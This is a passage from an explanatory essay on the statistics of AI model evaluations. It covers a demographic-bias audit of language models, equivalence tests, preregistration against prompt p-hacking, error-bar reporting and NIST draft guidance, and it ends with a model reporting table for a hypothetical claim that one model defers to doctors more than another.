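The correction changed at least one result. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White applicants (interval 0.016 to 0.074). That implies a p-value of about 0.003, which would be significant in a study with only one test, but in a family of 36 tests the smallest p-value must be 0.0014 or less to pass by itself. The models also rated Black job applicants slightly higher, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage in the ratings.

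### Placebo groups and planted disparities

An audit may find no disparities only because its analysis could not detect them. To check for this, the researchers added known disparities to the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
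| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty was 0.067 positions, so these controls provide little evidence that the analysis can detect effects of the size in dispute.

The researchers planted the disparities in the rankings rather than in the prompts, so they tested the analysis but not whether the models respond to names. The evaluators of models A and B could test both at once by adding a copy of A instructed to defer to doctors, then checking that the evaluation detects the difference.

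Placebo groups check for the opposite error, finding a gap where none exists. In most of the informative rankings, the applicants differed in quality as well as in name, which disguised the purpose of the test. Vohra and Ravikiran built a matching set of rankings in which all four names were associated with the same race and gender, then divided the names into arbitrary groups. Any gap between these groups must come from chance or a flaw in the design.

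The placebos exposed a flaw in a different measurement. The researchers showed the models their earlier requests and asked a multiple-choice question about what each request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the disguised rankings, but also for 74% of the placebos, which had no demographic contrast. When the models answered in their own words, these rates fell to 2% and 5%. The list of options had evidently suggested the answer. Without the placebos, the researchers might have concluded that their disguise had failed.

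### How can evaluators show that a difference is small?

A non-significant result can mean that the difference is small or that the test was weak. An **equivalence test** helps distinguish these cases. Before seeing the results, the evaluators choose a margin, Δ, usually the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above −Δ and one for whether it is below +Δ. If both are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that the true difference is between −Δ and +Δ. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

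Each one-sided test requires the estimate *d* to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside its margin, so the two conditions are

d − 1.645 × SE > −Δ and d + 1.645 × SE < Δ

This is the same as asking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between the margins.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results. The rating margin of 0.090 points was the advantage Lukk found for Black applicants, and the rank margin of 0.067 positions was the penalty for Asian applicants. The table shows Vohra and Ravikiran's comparisons of Black and White job applicants.

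| Format | Estimate | 90% interval | Margin | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.047 points | 0.009 to 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Rankings, first 150 sets | 0.03 positions | −0.12 to 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.325 |
| Rankings, all 750 sets | 0.008 positions | −0.036 to 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.013 |

In the first row, the interval excludes both zero and 0.090. Taken alone, this result suggests a real advantage for Black applicants, though a smaller one than in the charity study. "Equivalent" therefore means only that the difference is within the margin. The test doesn't rule out an advantage of 0.05 points, which may matter to some readers.

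The second row is inconclusive because the interval contains zero and extends past the margin on both sides. After seeing this result, the researchers collected 600 more sets of rankings. This was one of five extensions they ran after the main analysis. They labeled these as extensions and kept them out of the family of 36. With the extra data, the interval fits inside the margin.

Deciding to collect more data after seeing a result can bias the combined estimate. Here it probably didn't matter, because the 600 new sets alone give a 90% interval of about −0.04 to 0.05, which also fits.

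The choice of margin matters more. Lukk's penalty was 0.050 positions when the purpose of the test was obvious, 0.075 when it was disguised, and 0.067 when the two were pooled. The interval reaches 0.052, so the test would have failed with a margin of 0.050. The last row compares Black with White applicants, while Lukk's ranking penalty was for Asian applicants, so the result rules out a penalty of that size for Black applicants but not for Asian applicants.

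The evaluators of A and B would need far more data to show that the two models treat a group alike. Suppose a hospital wouldn't care about a gap under 10 points. On the 180 prompts from other users, the gap was 5 points with a standard error of 5.3. The 90% interval runs from about −4 to 14, which includes gaps above 10, so equivalence isn't established. With 20 prompts, the interval extends about 26 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed gap of zero wouldn't establish equivalence. If the models are alike, the evaluators need about 430 prompts for an 80% chance of showing it, or half as many if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

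### A bias of −0.32 that came from the applications

The audit itself once produced a large false bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of the hiring ratings with reworded instructions, the models appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations lower than White ones (interval −0.42 to −0.22), a gap that chance couldn't explain. The original wording had produced no such gap, so the small change in instructions seemed to have made the models biased.

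The two groups had different applications. The main audit paired every application with every name, but the rerun used only some of the pairings. Cycling through a list of 12 applications and a list of 40 names in step pairs each application with only every fourth name, because 12 and 40 are both multiples of four. The Black names in the rerun ended up on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 even with the original wording, against 3.39 for those paired with White names.

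When the researchers compared the effect of the new wording on the same applications, the gap fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. In a further run, where each application had the same number of names from each group, the gap was +0.01.

This is the same problem as when the doctor prompts all happen to be medical, and it arose in a study designed to avoid it. Evaluators can catch such errors by comparing the groups on something the cue can't have affected, such as the scores for the same requests without any cue. They need to repeat this check for every subset they analyze.

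### What the audit leaves open

The smallest ranking gap that the audit could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. Both exceed the published penalty of 0.067, so a penalty of that size could exist in either domain and the audit could miss it.

The audit also allowed ties, while the earlier audits had forced the models to rank applicants. When the applications were identical apart from the name, the models tied them every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show either that the models were hiding a racial preference or that they had none. Part of the reversal that Lukk found may depend on forcing the models to choose.

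Names were the only cue to race in the audit, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure how well their models inferred race from them. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often failed to make this inference. Indicating race through dialect or an explicit statement might give different results. The audit also had only 12 invented applications per domain, and most of the models ran with reasoning turned off.

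Vohra and Ravikiran also tested Lukk's original charity materials on the same five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but both intervals included zero, so it is still unclear whether the reversal is specific to those materials or was never reliable.

The researchers' broadest conclusion is that verdicts reflect how an audit is constructed more than they reflect demographic bias. The main evidence is that being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. But the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish which is larger. They acknowledge this and warn against treating their results as a certificate of fairness.

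### Does preregistration work for a model that anyone can query?

Preregistration means filing a dated record of the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. It lets readers check that the evaluators didn't choose the group, the test or the margin to suit the results. Vohra and Ravikiran say they fixed their primary test and 36 comparisons in advance, but their paper doesn't link to a dated plan, so readers can't check this from the paper.

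In a study of people, a plan filed before recruitment is convincing because the answers don't exist yet. But evaluators can query a released model at any time, including before they file a plan. They could privately try 50 versions of the doctor prompts, find one that makes A look deferential, file a plan to use that version, and then "confirm" the result. The p-value would be worthless even though the plan's date was accurate.

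Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Researchers develop their method on current models, then preregister it along with rules for which future models are eligible. They run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterward, so they cannot tune their prompts on that model before preregistering.

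The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same combination also produced a hack on the next model released.

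| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Carried over | All usable results that were hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 26% | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 27% | 24% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They filed their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

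The food diary figures are less impressive in light of the last column, which is calculated from the published results. A combination that had produced a hack on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next, which suggests that most of these hacks were chance fluctuations rather than successful manipulation. With 100 diaries, a rate has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. The peer review results are better evidence of real manipulation, because hacks carried over about twice as often as expected from the overall rate, although the protocol would still have stopped most of them.

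Waiting for a new model isn't enough unless the researcher also commits to a plan. Four of the six models released after the plan allowed at least one hack, which a researcher who was free to search could have found. Someone who filed a plan on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about ten days for a new model.

The proposal suits research that uses a model as a measuring tool, such as a text classifier, where any good model would do. It can't settle whether model A defers to doctors more than model B, because that claim is about two specific models. To test that claim, the evaluators should file the plan before anyone writes the prompts, so that the prompts are the unseen part. They can also apply the proposal to the scorer by committing to rescore every answer with the next eligible model.

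### What evaluators report now

Few published evaluations have safeguards like these. Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical tests, according to a figure cited in Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

More developers now put error bars on their charts, but Arawjo found that the bars nearly always show one standard error either side of the score. Such a range contains the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to assume it almost always does. If two equally long bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when they show one standard error and about 0.006 when they show 95% intervals. Readers therefore need a label saying what the bars show to judge how strong the evidence is.

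Error bars and "±" values are often unlabeled or vaguely labeled. Scale AI gives scores with a "±" and no explanation. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves unclear whether they are standard errors or intervals. If Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo's one good example is the evaluator METR, whose chart of the length of tasks models can complete has clearly labeled 95% intervals.

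Evaluators should plot the gap between A and B with its own interval, because separate error bars for A and B don't show the uncertainty in the gap. For the doctor prompts, bars of one standard error run from 60% to 80% for A and from 24% to 46% for B, which makes the difference look decisive. If the bars show 95% intervals instead, they run from 50% to 90% and from 14% to 56%, and the overlap makes it look as if there is no difference.

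Official guidance is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of a voluntary guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. In July, NAAIMES's guide still linked to that draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a newer draft on November 24, which covers a different kind of evaluation and is open for comment until February 22.

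According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft distinguishes the two sources of chance error in Miller's equation, the sampling of answers and the sampling of prompts. It warns that an analysis may not account for variation due to prompt format. It also asks evaluators to consider reporting results for each item as well as averages, to qualify their claims, and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts. The Princeton researchers want the draft to also require several runs of each task, so that readers can tell a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably.

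This is good advice, but it isn't written for claims like the one about doctors. The NIST draft focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties. NAAIMES explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways. But it also recommends that evaluators who revise their prompts or scoring instructions record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which applies directly to such claims.

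### A report on the doctor claim

The table shows what the evaluators could publish about A and B if they had compared ten professions on four traits, made all 20 doctor prompts medical, and opened each one with "As a physician, I'm certain that". Several of the items are also in a checklist by Lin, which includes the unit of analysis, the plan for multiple tests and any departures from the original design.

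| Item | Entry for the doctor claim |
|---|---|
| How the evaluators chose the group | After seeing results for ten professions, because doctors had the largest gap; no preregistration |
| Models and settings | Exact versions of A and B, dates of the requests, temperature, system prompt |
| Prompts and clusters | 20 doctor prompts and 180 others; 20 separate doctor questions by one author; one answer per model to each |
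| Paired results | Both models deferred on 5 doctor prompts, only A on 9, only B on 2, neither on 4 |
| Gap with doctors | 35 points (95% interval 3 to 61); paired exact test, p = 0.065 |
| Scoring | A language model with published instructions; two of A's answers were borderline, and the gap is 25 points without them |
| Every test run | 40 comparisons between A and B (ten professions, four traits); corrected p = 1 |
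| Interaction | Gap is 30 points larger with doctors than with other users (−1 to 61) |
| Adjusted interaction | 0 points (−41 to 41) against other medical prompts only; topic is a confounder because the evaluators chose it |
| Cue variants | One opening; no matched neutral cue and no version that sounds unsure |
| Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | 44 points |
| Released data | All 200 prompts, 400 answers and scores, scoring instructions, code, and discarded versions of the prompts |

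The evaluators could report that A deferred more than B on 20 medical prompts from a confident physician, that this was the largest of ten gaps, and that they don't yet know whether the profession, the topic or the confidence explains it. They could no longer make the broader claim that "A defers to doctors more than B," but other researchers would know what to test next.

### What to do first when time is short

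Filling in every row may be too much for a small team. The most valuable entries are how the evaluators chose the group and how many comparisons they looked at. These take two sentences to write, and only the evaluators can supply them. A reader who receives a perfect dataset on doctors can't tell whether the evaluators also tested nine other professions and left them out.

Next, evaluators should release every prompt, answer and score so that readers can pair the models' answers, allow for clusters, compute the interaction and try their own adjustments, even if the evaluators did none of this. Evaluators who keep prompts private so that developers can't train models on them can still publish the scores for each numbered prompt, with its group, topic and cluster, and let an outside researcher inspect the text.

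Evaluators who single out a group in their headline should, above all, report the interaction and its interval themselves, because most people will read only the headline. Equivalence margins and planted disparities are less urgent for a claim that two models differ, but they are essential when a developer wants to announce that its model treats two groups alike, because a small or careless test is more likely to miss a difference.

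Evaluators with money left for more data should spend it on new doctor prompts with several different cues, written after they file the plan. New prompts are more useful than any further analysis of the original 20. Together with the dated plan, they also give outsiders something to check, which reporting templates lack because evaluators fill them in themselves. Thomas and colleagues point out that checklists have had limited effect in research for this reason.
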